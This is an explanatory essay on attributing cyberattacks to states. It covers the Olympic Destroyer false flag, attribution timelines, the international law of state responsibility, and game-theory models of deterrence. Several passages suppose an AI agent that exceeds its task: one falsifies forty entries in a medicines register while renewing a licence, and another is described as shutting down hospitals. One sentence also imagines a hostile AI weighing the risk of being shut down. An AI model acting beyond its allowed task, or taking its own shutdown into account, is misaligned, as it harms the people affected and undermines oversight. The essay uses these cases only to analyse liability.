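The disguise at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was much more elaborate. On 9 February, as the opening ceremony began, a destructive program that researchers called Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and disrupted other services. It also reached two resort hotels, a supplier of ski-resort software and the technology company Atos in France, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. Security companies soon agreed on how the program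 worked, but SecurityWeek reported that some blamed North Korea while others blamed China or Russia.

The North Korean theory was based on the part of the program that erased files. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* compares this code with older malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of the North Korean group Lazarus. Both programs overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Kaspersky considered this only a weak link, since the deletion routines also differed slightly.

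A second resemblance seemed far stronger. Microsoft's programming tools insert a small record, the "Rich header", into the programs they build. It lists the versions of the tools used, and few people look at it. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains that it matched known Lazarus components completely and matched no other file, clean or malicious, that the company had seen. Kaspersky's researchers provisionally concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

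Kaspersky's researchers changed their minds about Lazarus because what they found on an infected server at a hotel near the Games was inconsistent with the group's usual methods, and its motive was unclear. They then checked the header by hand against the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed Microsoft tools from the 1990s, but the program contained traces of much newer ones. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file into the program. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) reported the finding a month after the attack.

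The episode shows how much a likelihood ratio depends on the alternative being considered. A perfect match with Lazarus, and with nothing else, seems to be overwhelming evidence if the only alternative is that an unrelated programmer produced the same header by chance, but it is very weak evidence if the alternative is a forger, who would also produce a perfect match. ITPro reported that Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told journalists that, to his knowledge, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. He thought the attackers expected someone to find it and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

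Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. The attackers' infrastructure revealed more about who they were. Adamov and Carlsson cite its reuse as the mistake that led investigators to Sandworm, a GRU group also known as Unit 74455. Michael Matonis, a FireEye analyst, had traced booby-trapped documents to a domain name that the FBI had already linked to the 2016 hacking of American state election systems. Because other people had been keeping these records since 2016, the attackers could not change them as they could their own program.

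A false flag may be useful even if it fails to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. The Cipher Brief suggests that the aim is often to weaken public confidence in attribution, which makes it harder for a government to respond. Within about two weeks of the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, unnamed American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. The public debate went on for much longer. The United States and Britain formally blamed the GRU in October 2020.

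### Time to know and time to speak

The table gives the time from discovery to a government's formal public accusation for each of eight operations. It also lists any press reports or early statements that indicate investigators had an answer before then.

| Operation | Discovered | Earlier sign of an answer | Formal public attribution | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, theft and destruction of data | 24 November 2014 | Unclear | US names North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
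| TV5Monde, sabotage | 8 April 2015 | Press reports of Russian suspects, June 2015 | France names the GRU, 29 April 2025 | 10 years |
| Democratic National Committee, stolen emails | Late April 2016 | US agencies reportedly at high confidence, July 2016 | US names Russia, 7 October 2016 | Over 5 months |
| WannaCry, a self-spreading ransom program | 12 May 2017 | US agency reportedly at moderate confidence, June 2017 | US names North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 7 months |
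| NotPetya, a destructive program spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | CIA reportedly at high confidence, November 2017 | UK and US name Russia, 15 February 2018 | Over 7 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018 | Unnamed US officials blame Russia, February 2018 | US and UK name the GRU, 19 October 2020 | 32 months |
| SolarWinds, spying through software updates | December 2020 | US says "likely Russian", 5 January 2021 | US names Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 4 months |
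| Polish energy companies, sabotage | 29 December 2025 | Unclear | Poland's prime minister blames groups tied to Russian services, 15 January 2026 | 17 days |

For TV5Monde and Olympic Destroyer, nearly all of the delay came after someone had a good idea who was responsible. The same seems true of WannaCry, though less clearly, because the leaked judgment was made with moderate confidence and the agencies may have spent the following months improving it. Victims can also assign blame sooner than their allies. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya four days after the attack, more than seven months before London and Washington did.

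The decision to name a culprit publicly is political. In C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), Jim Richberg, then the US national intelligence manager for cyber, said intelligence agencies owe policymakers a judgment even when they lack direct proof and have only moderate confidence. Officials decide separately whether to publish that judgment, weighing publication against current diplomacy and the risk of revealing how they found out. Richberg thought they could say more, since naming a culprit on the basis of "something about their infrastructure" reveals little.

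Sometimes the public learns that a state was involved but not which one. In October 2025 the American technology company F5 disclosed that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had broken into its network (House Homeland Security Committee, *Cyber Threat Snapshot*, 2025), but it did not name the state.

Earlier preparation helped the United States attribute the Sony attack quickly. Lin notes that it had reportedly placed monitoring equipment on systems that North Korea might use. The public could not see the evidence from this monitoring, and according to Edwards (2017), experts doubted the accusation until the FBI released more evidence. Companies without such access may need longer than governments. Mandiant gave the SolarWinds intruders a provisional label, UNC2452, so that it could warn customers at once. It merged UNC2452 into the known Russian group APT29 many months later,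 after the US government had already named the agency responsible.

Counting from discovery also leaves out the time before an attack is noticed. The SolarWinds campaign had run for nine months before anyone reported it, according to American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*. Even the fastest case in the table took 17 days, too slow to help an official who has to decide tonight whether to shut down an AI agent. Rid and Buchanan warned that in a crisis political events may move faster than attribution.

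### How much of this is solved

Rid and Buchanan argued that the design of the internet does not let attackers hide, because one mistake is enough to expose an intruder and intruders reliably make mistakes. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, likewise wrote that states had become better at attribution and that investigators had attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to conventional wisdom. The table partly supports them. Attackers posed as jihadists in 2015 and as North Koreans in 2018, and both times investigators recognized the deception within months.

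Published cases may overstate how often attribution succeeds, because the public hears mainly about the successes. Grindal and colleagues found a named culprit in 85% of their incidents, but they acknowledge that critics call such databases the tip of the iceberg. Their database also included an incident only if someone had already linked it to a state, so it would omit an intrusion that nobody noticed or that everybody took for a fault. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper on how security companies describe attackers, notes that some attributions look "laughably simple" while other cases stay a mystery. Rid and Buchanan concede that the most convincing published evidence usually came from an operator's carelessness, so the most careful operators are probably under-represented.

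Investigators can also agree on the state responsible but disagree about which unit or person carried out the attack. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers used destructive software called WhisperGate against Ukrainian government systems while pretending to be Poles. Researchers agreed that the GRU was responsible, but several thought the unit was Sandworm. In September 2024, nearly 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors unsealed charges against five officers of a different GRU unit, 29155, which is better known for sabotage and assassination. They had also charged a young civilian, Amin Stigal. In 2025 the news site The Insider reported that it was Stigal's father who had run the operations. In Poland's case too, the security company ESET and the country's computer emergency team had pointed to different Russian groups by the end of January 2026.

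Adamov and Carlsson used WhisperGate to test whether software could do better. They gave eight standard machine-learning programs the traces from the attack and a list of ten groups to choose from. Five programs ranked Sandworm first, and three chose Ember Bear, which the researchers identify with Unit 29155. OpenAI's ChatGPT also favoured Sandworm, at 80%, when given the same traces without further background. Like many human analysts, the programs that favoured Sandworm picked a group closely related to the one responsible.

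The list of ten matters more than the score, because the researchers classed every group on it as Russian and state-sponsored. No program choosing from that list could have identified the attacker as a criminal from Brazil or somebody entirely new. Human investigators can consider suspects outside a fixed list, but much of their success in identifying attacks by major states also comes from already knowing the groups. They have watched these groups for years and have files on their servers, tools and working hours. Kuehn (2023) describes the work as matching an attacker's methods to those of known groups.

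Investigators would have no such file on an AI agent acting on its own. It might rent no servers and work no regular hours, and if it used common tools, its methods could resemble those of a dozen known groups. Later experiments suggest that AI attackers make the habits analysts rely on harder to distinguish. The record from 2013 to 2020 is therefore good evidence that investigators can recognise Russia, China or North Korea, given time, but much weaker evidence that they would notice when the culprit was none of them.

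## 2012–2026: the evidence and law behind a public accusation

Whether a government is legally responsible for what a group of hackers did depends on the law of state responsibility, the rules of international law on when an act counts as the act of a state. Recognising the group does not settle the question. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, still thought it necessary to say that international law applied to cyberspace. His successor, Egan (2016), in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace*, separated the legal question from the questions of what the facts are and whether it is politically wise to name the culprit.

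Even if a government proves that another state read its files, it may have no claim under international law. Most lawyers think that international law does not forbid spying, though the victim's own laws usually do.

### When an act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the tests in its articles. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely rely on them.

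Under Article 4, any act of a state organ, such as an army, ministry or local authority, is an act of the state. Article 7 adds that this holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If GRU officers sabotaged the 2018 Winter Olympics as part of their work, Russia is responsible even if no one in the Kremlin approved the plan.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Mačák reads these as three separate tests, so an instruction could be enough even if the state did not supervise the work.

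Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, applied this idea to the students who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran had not ordered the seizure, but its leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. A government that merely approves of a hack has not adopted it as its own, so it is not responsible under Article 11.

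### Hackers on a ministry's payroll

Article 8 does not say how much control a state must have, and international courts have given different answers. Suppose a trade ministry pays freelance hackers monthly, gives them malware and a list of health agencies that interest it, and sends an official to plan the campaign with them every week. The hackers then add forty false entries to another country's medicines register. Investigators can prove all of this but cannot find an order to add the entries.

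The ICJ's test comes from the 1986 Nicaragua case about US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court required the state to have "effective control" of the operations in which the wrongs occurred. Paying and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its overall campaign are not enough. Under this test the forty entries are probably not the ministry's act. To show that they were, investigators would need something like a message ordering the hackers to alter the register. The ministry would still be responsible for supplying the money and malware, as the United States was for its support of the contras.

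The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in the Tadić case of 1999. Financing and equipping a group is not enough to meet this test, but a state that also helps to plan and supervise the group's activities does not have to order each operation. The weekly meetings might well satisfy the test.

Effective control is the safer standard for an accuser to assume. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, Tadić was about an individual's guilt and which laws of war applied. The ICJ declined in 2007 to use Tadić's overall control test for state responsibility. The tribunal had also designed that test for organised military groups, which a few freelancers may not resemble. To show effective control, investigators need to know what the ministry told the hackers about one specific operation. Server records seldom show that, so the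 legal case may depend on an informant or an intercepted message.

### How much proof an accusation needs

No treaty specifies how strong a government's evidence must be before it publicly accuses another state. Egan argued that a state judges the facts for itself and must act reasonably, but that international law does not require absolute certainty or oblige the state to reveal its evidence, even before it responds. Governments may still publish evidence to win over allies.

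Britain took much the same view. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018), Attorney General Wright said that a state has no legal duty to publish the information behind an attribution and need not always accuse anyone publicly. But he said a victim state must be confident of its attribution before taking countermeasures.

UN expert groups have asked for slightly more. Banks notes that a 2015 report said accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated" but did not say what evidence would suffice. The United Nations (2021) report repeated the phrase, along with a warning that tracing an operation to a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame that state. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) described the experts' conclusions on international law as "exceptional and cautious". They were mainly cautious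 about evidence, since governments can agree that accusations need support without agreeing on how much.

Governments vary widely in how much evidence they give for a public accusation. The American statement of October 2016 blaming Russia for the theft of Democratic Party emails offered none, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an article by Banks. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mentioned evidence or gave a level of confidence.

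### Should accusers have to show their evidence?

Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argued that a government that publicly blames a state for a cyberattack should have to release enough evidence for other governments, companies or researchers to check the claim. Under this rule, a government could still keep an attack secret.

Her main worry is a false accusation that nobody can disprove. In her example, a city loses power, and the government immediately and falsely blames a cyberattack by a rival. It offers no evidence, so the rival has nothing specific to rebut. The accuser can then cite the supposed attack as a precedent and claim that power grids are legitimate targets. Allies may not catch such an error either. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that its allies had attributed to Russia, while acknowledging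 that it did not have the primary forensic evidence.

The usual objection to publishing evidence is that it compromises intelligence sources. In the Sony case, the FBI answered its critics by revealing that the hackers had mistakenly exposed internet addresses that only North Korea used. This made the accusation more convincing, but it also showed North Korea which mistake to avoid.

Eichensehr accepts that some accusations would have to stay private, but argues that American indictments have contained a good deal of detail without ruining intelligence work, and that governments can often rely on evidence from private companies. Her model is Mandiant's report on the Chinese army. Her argument is persuasive for well-known groups that several companies already track, but less so for an intruder that nobody has seen before, because the government's only evidence may come from a secret source.

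Her proposal would also be hard to apply to AI agents. Outsiders might need logs from the company that hosted the model to check the accusation, and the accusing government may not have those logs or be free to publish them. The duty to provide evidence also applies only when a government names a state, so a government that blamed a rogue AI would not have to provide any, even if it had chosen that explanation to avoid a quarrel with a powerful neighbour.

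The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have all denied that international law requires states to disclose their evidence. A customary rule of international law forms only when states follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. As long as these governments describe publishing evidence as a policy choice, their disclosures do little to create a duty.

### Indictments, confidence levels and courts

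A criminal indictment is a less rigorous way to accuse a state than it looks. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counted more than a dozen American indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, ten of them in 2018. A grand jury needs only probable cause, which the US Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability". Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt only at trial, and most of the accused hackers have never appeared in an American court.

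ODNI's definition of high confidence sounds stricter because it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Eichensehr cautions that analysts may not use that phrase the way a court would, and no judge reviews their conclusions.

| What the finding supports | Standard | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| US indictment | Probable cause | A grand jury, then a court if the defendant appears |
| US sanctions | A reasonable basis | A court, which gives the government wide latitude |
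| "High confidence" intelligence judgment | No reasonable doubt or alternative, in ODNI's guide | Other analysts and officials |
| Countermeasures | Reasonable conduct, but the accuser bears the risk of error | Other states, and rarely a court |
| Armed self-defence | "Clear and convincing" evidence, according to many scholars | Other states, the UN Security Council, sometimes the ICJ |
| Genocide claim against a state | "Fully conclusive" evidence | The ICJ |
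| Public accusation under Eichensehr's proposal | Enough evidence to check, roughly "more likely than not" | Governments, companies and researchers |

Davis concludes in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that states in effect need proof beyond reasonable doubt before taking countermeasures, because even a reasonable mistake about the culprit makes a countermeasure unlawful. Banks explains that by the time a state has such proof, the attack may have ended and the response may look like punishment, which the law of countermeasures does not allow.

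### When nobody ordered the attack

Suppose the forty entries came from a foreign private company's AI agent. The company had asked it to renew one licence, and no government official knew what it was doing. The agent is not an organ of a state, and no state instructed, directed or controlled it. Unless a government later adopts the entries as its own act, they are not the act of any state, so the victim has no right to take countermeasures over them.

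A state that cannot prove who attacked it may still have a complaint about how another state behaved. Due diligence is the idea that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice relied on it in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

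Under due diligence, the victim can notify the state where the AI agent is running and ask it to intervene. If that government knows about the intrusions and does nothing, its inaction may itself be wrongful. The duty does not cover the first eleven minutes, before anyone knew. It is also harder to apply if the agent runs on rented servers in several countries. Several European states say due diligence is binding in cyberspace, but Britain and the United States have not accepted that, and the UN expert reports list it among voluntary norms.

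A state that cannot blame another country for a cyberattack may still be able to justify acting against computers there by pleading necessity. Eichensehr, in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, stresses that a victim may take countermeasures only against the responsible state, but necessity has no such requirement. Article 25 excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A government might use the plea to disable a foreign server from which an agent was shutting down hospitals.

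The government could not use the plea over forty false licences, because it could suspend the register instead. It also could not use the plea if it had contributed to the danger, which might exclude a government whose own badly configured agent caused the trouble. Even if the plea is valid, the government might still have to pay for the damage it does.

Under domestic law, a court might order a careless developer or operator to pay compensation, and a regulator might force changes to the product. Criminal charges are harder to bring, because the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and here no person intended that. Australia may face a similar difficulty if a breach by an AI agent in 2026 leads to a police referral. A judgment may also be worthless if the developer has no assets in the victim's country, or if the operator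 downloaded the model and ran it anonymously. A finding that a company is liable does not make its government responsible.

The cause of an incident can also affect who pays for the damage. After NotPetya, insurers cited exclusions for acts of war to refuse claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because governments had attributed the attack to the Russian military. An exclusion that depends on a hostile government would be hard to apply to an AI agent that no government sent.

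### A framework that assumes a commander

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a proposal called the Tripartite Attribution Framework for attacks by autonomous systems. It has three levels, which investigators assess separately:

- Technical attribution asks which state's system carried out the attack. Several independent pieces of forensic evidence should point to the same state.
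- Operational attribution asks who deployed the system. The proof is a record showing which unit or commander configured and activated it.
- Command attribution asks whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would commit and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

Malik and colleagues apply these levels to three operations. For NotPetya, they find sufficient technical evidence against Russia but no public record of who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine. For Stuxnet, the technical evidence is strong, but the other two levels are not met. For Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion campaign that they describe as AI-driven, the technical evidence is weak and the chain of command is unknown.

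The framework usefully prevents investigators from treating a match in the code as proof of an order. It also shows why commanders are difficult to blame. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough to convict a superior. A commander may know what an AI system can do and still receive no warning before it acts. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court has a broader "should have known" rule, but Malik and colleagues do not think it clearly covers such cases.

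The company's licence-renewal agent had no commander, so investigators would find no one at the command level. At the technical level, they can identify the model and the server, but no state controlled either. At the operational level, they may find the employee who set up the agent, but that employee was not acting for a state.

A commander may have existed even if the command level is empty. Stuxnet's is empty too, presumably because the governments involved kept their records secret. Investigators looking only at the results could not distinguish an agent that nobody sent from a covert operation whose planners hid their records. The framework can organise evidence against a state that investigators already suspect. To show that an AI acted alone, investigators would need positive evidence, such as a complete log of the instructions it received.

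Malik and colleagues also propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could currently receive such a notice lawfully. Investigators could later use these notices to check a claim that no one had authorised an attack, although the committees would still depend on governments to report honestly.

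### Could a state say that its AI acted alone?

A state that deployed the AI through its army or a ministry would struggle to disclaim responsibility for what it did. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 4 makes the conduct of such a system the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine chose the individual action. Article 7 supports this view, since it already makes a state responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. Its drafters had people and institutions in mind, but it would be strange if a government could escape that responsibility by using software in place of an officer.

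A state probably could not excuse the incident as an unforeseen event either. Article 23 excuses a state when an event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state accepted the risk, and a government that releases an autonomous agent onto foreign networks has arguably done both.

The state might do better by arguing that it broke no rule. Unlawful intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, which many experts understand as an act meant to take away the other state's freedom of choice. If an agent damaged a foreign register while pursuing an unrelated task, its conduct may not count as coercion. That conduct would still be the state's act, but the victim would have to identify another obligation that it violated.

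A state could avoid responsibility more easily by using a proxy. If a private contractor ran the agent, the accuser would have to prove that the state instructed, directed or effectively controlled the operation. The state could say that it had hired the contractor for research and that the agent went beyond its task. The contractor's logs might disprove this, but they would probably be in the accused state's territory. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ allowed a victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other side controlled the proof, but few cyber disputes reach court.

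Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous system causes within the limits of its authorisation. But the state would escape responsibility if it showed both that the system had been under a high degree of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. None of the eleven past operations they scored would meet the control requirement, although they describe the scoring as illustrative. Even so, this exception could give governments a defence that Articles 4 and 7 do not clearly provide.

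A state also weakens its own position by claiming that an AI acted alone, because it admits that the system was its own, which its accusers may have been unable to prove. It can then no longer say it did not know of the danger, and other governments can ask what it has done to stop the agent.

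## 2017–2020: models of retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

Even after its lawyers are satisfied, a government still has to decide whether retaliating, or even naming a suspect, would benefit it. Two groups of American researchers studied that decision using game theory, a method for working out each side's best choice given what the other is likely to do. Both asked when the threat of punishment would deter attackers who might not be identified.

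### When a victim should keep quiet

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) described a two-player "blame game". An attacker decides whether to strike, and if it does, the victim decides whether to blame it. Blame can range from a public accusation to a counterattack.

The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, meaning whether blame would hurt it. A state might be vulnerable because its own networks are easy to attack or because exposure would damage it diplomatically. A "knowledgeable" victim also knows whether the attacker is vulnerable. Other victims either cannot trace the attack convincingly or cannot tell whether blame would hurt the attacker, so they rely on v, their estimate of the probability that it is vulnerable. The attacker can only guess how much the victim knows.

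A victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gains g. If the attacker is not vulnerable, the victim loses C, because it looks powerless or provokes another attack. Silence costs n, mostly in public anger. A victim without full knowledge therefore expects vg − (1 − v)C from blaming and −n from silence, and should blame only when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

With made-up values of g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the victim should speak up only if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above 0.5. If public anger raises n to 4, that threshold drops to 0.2, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

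Silence can be the better choice even for a victim that knows exactly who attacked. In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues argue that Syria probably knew who had done it but could not punish Israel, and that accusing Israel without punishing it would have made Syria look weak. By contrast, they think public pressure pushed the United States in 2016 to blame Russia for the stolen Democratic Party emails, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

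A vulnerable attacker facing a victim confident enough to blame it should hold back if the blame would do it more harm than the attack would do it good. If the victim might be unsure, the attacker has to weigh the chance that the victim is confident. When the gain is a third of the possible loss, for example, attacking is worthwhile unless that chance is above one in three. An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack, however good the victim's investigators are. For this reason, Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving only its own attribution, though peace would be more stable if both sides improved theirs.

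They also considered a case where two states are at peace and a third party attacks one of them, or an accident looks like an attack. If the victim is confident enough that the other state is to blame, it retaliates, and the wrongly blamed state may hit back. An AI agent acting on its own could set off such an exchange.

The blame game model, however, has only one suspect. It also does not distinguish doubt about who attacked from doubt about whether blame would hurt the attacker, so it cannot describe how suspicion shifts among several possible culprits.

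### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers. At most one attacker has an opportunity at a time, and it attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence about the incident, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. Because the signal is imperfect, the defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, as Iran did with Stuxnet, or suspect the wrong party, as the United States did in Solar Sunrise.

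The defender combines the signal with what it knows about each attacker's habits. Leaving out false alarms, its suspicion of attacker i after signal s is

pᵢπᵢ(s) / Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ(s)

Here pᵢ is the probability that attacker i attacks, and πᵢ(s) is the probability that its attacks produce signal s. The denominator adds up the product of these two probabilities for every attacker. The priors come from attack rates and the likelihood ratios from the traces.

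A defender gains y, a value between 0 and 1, from retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one. The expected benefit of retaliation is therefore positive only when suspicion is above 1 − y, the retaliation cutoff. A defender with y = 0.6 has a cutoff of 0.40, and one with a lower y needs to be more certain.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and everyone else less whenever it detects an attack. The others face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues see this pattern in false flags. The US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, where Iran was already a natural suspect. The process has a limit because suspicion depends on relative attack rates. If every attacker doubled its rate, each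 would be at least as suspect as before.

A government therefore cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. If the United States concentrates on China and Russia, other countries have more freedom to attack, and their attacks make Chinese and Russian ones harder to attribute.

### How better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country, and another third of the Saudi attacks look Israeli. Iran retaliates against a country if the probability that it was the attacker is above 75%. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

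Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi with a probability of only 0.38, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. That lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to about 0.62, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can.

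This happens because the newly detected attacks are unusually hard to trace to a culprit. If they were as easy to trace as the attacks Iran already caught, better detection would always strengthen deterrence. A government still needs to find intrusions so that it can repair the damage.

Very strong evidence can also make attacks more likely. Suppose American analysts learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code. Finding the code after an attack would prove North Korea's guilt, but not finding it would now suggest innocence, so the United States would be less willing to retaliate without it. In a numerical example by Baliga and colleagues, this raises the probability of an attack from one quarter to one third.

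### An illustration with AI incidents

This example extends the model to AI and is not a result of the paper. In any month, each of two states attacks a government with probability 0.10. Their attacks leave identical traces, so the π terms cancel and, after an attack, the government assigns each state a 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 probability of being responsible. Its retaliation cutoff is 0.40. AI agents acting without instructions then begin to cause incidents that leave the same traces, with probability 0.20 a month.

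| Possible cause | Probability per month | Suspicion before AI incidents | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| State B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AI agent | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Suspicion of each state falls below the cutoff, although neither has changed its behaviour. Both can now attack without facing retaliation, and each could quadruple its rate of attack before suspicion rose back to 0.40.

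The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that months with two incidents are rare enough to ignore. If the three causes are independent, counting those months changes the suspicion of each state to about 0.53 before and 0.28 after, so the conclusion stands.

The assumption of identical traces matters more. If investigators found a clue more than four times as likely in a state's attack as in an AI incident, suspicion of each state would rise above 0.40 again. But suspicion of either state could not pass 0.50 unless another clue distinguished between the two.

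With a cutoff of 0.40, the government would retaliate against both states before the AI incidents begin, even though only one of them committed the attack. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that a real victim would be unlikely to do this. A cutoff above one half rules it out, but AI incidents can still protect an attacker from retaliation. If the states attack with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, suspicion of the more active one starts at 0.75 and falls to about 0.38 once the AI incidents begin, below a cutoff of 0.60.

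### Actors that do not respond to threats

After the change, the AI agent is the only suspect above the cutoff, but retaliation may have no effect on it. A threat deters an actor only if the actor learns of it, expects to be caught and would lose something it cares about. An agent trying to renew a licence may never learn of the threat, and it has no economy or reputation to protect. In the blame game, it would count as an attacker that is not vulnerable. A more capable hostile AI might weigh the risk of being shut down and so behave more like the attackers in the models.

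People do respond to threats. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 runs of a war game in which players chose an action, saw the other players' threats and could then change their minds. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack, though players seldom used them against cyber operations.

Baliga and colleagues come closest to the AI case when they discuss independent hackers, like the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise. They argue that if confusion with such hackers makes the United States unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks, the United States would deter Iraq better if it could not detect the hackers at all. This would not change the hackers' own incentives.

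An actor that ignores threats also makes it harder to keep deterring everyone else. If retaliation persuaded both states in the illustration to halve their attacks, the AI agent would account for two-thirds of the remaining incidents, and suspicion of each state would fall to about 0.17. A government that kept retaliating at the old rate would hit innocent states more often. Baliga and colleagues make a similar point about false alarms, which make up a larger share of apparent attacks as real attacks become rarer.

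A government can instead threaten whoever can restrain the attacker. Edwards and colleagues cite Israel's 2008 warning that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets that another group, Islamic Jihad, fired from Gaza. By their account, Hamas usually restrained the group afterwards. Governments could put similar pressure on an AI agent's operator or developer if they can identify them.

### Real governments and simulated crises

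Governments rarely retaliate on the strength of one signal, but the "signal" in Baliga and colleagues' model includes all the evidence the defender has. The defender still decides only once, whereas real governments can wait for more evidence, consult allies or ask the suspected state for help. Officials faced this choice in a 2025 exercise.

Governments have shown restraint after cyberattacks. In the early 2000s, hackers stole American military data in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain, which investigators traced to internet addresses in China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of retaliation to uncertainty about the culprit. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) gives the optimists' argument that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response. One possible exception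 is Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Restraint does not prove that a government doubted who the culprit was, because the blame game predicts that some victims will stay silent even when they are certain who attacked them.

*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends a selective policy in which governments act aggressively when they have the right information and accept that they cannot answer every attack.

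Crisis simulations give some direct evidence of how doubt about the culprit affects retaliation. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which experts played members of the US cabinet after a deadly cyberattack. In the game where Russia was the suspect, one security company was highly confident of its guilt, another blamed activists, and the National Security Agency had not decided. Some players wanted to accuse Russia anyway, while others refused to respond yet. One player complained of being "not sure who to impose costs against". In the Iran game, where intelligence agencies were highly confident of Iran's guilt, the players immediately called for military strikes.

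Harding found that greater uncertainty led to slower and more tentative responses. The games cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the attack attributed to Iran killed thousands of people while the one attributed to Russia killed only a few, and Iran is also a weaker opponent. In the game with China, the players worried less about attribution because China was moving against Taiwan at the same time. The political context made up for weak evidence, much as it had in 1998. Most players in all three games said that the attacker's intent did not matter. If real officials felt the same way, they might respond without asking whether anyone had ordered the attack.

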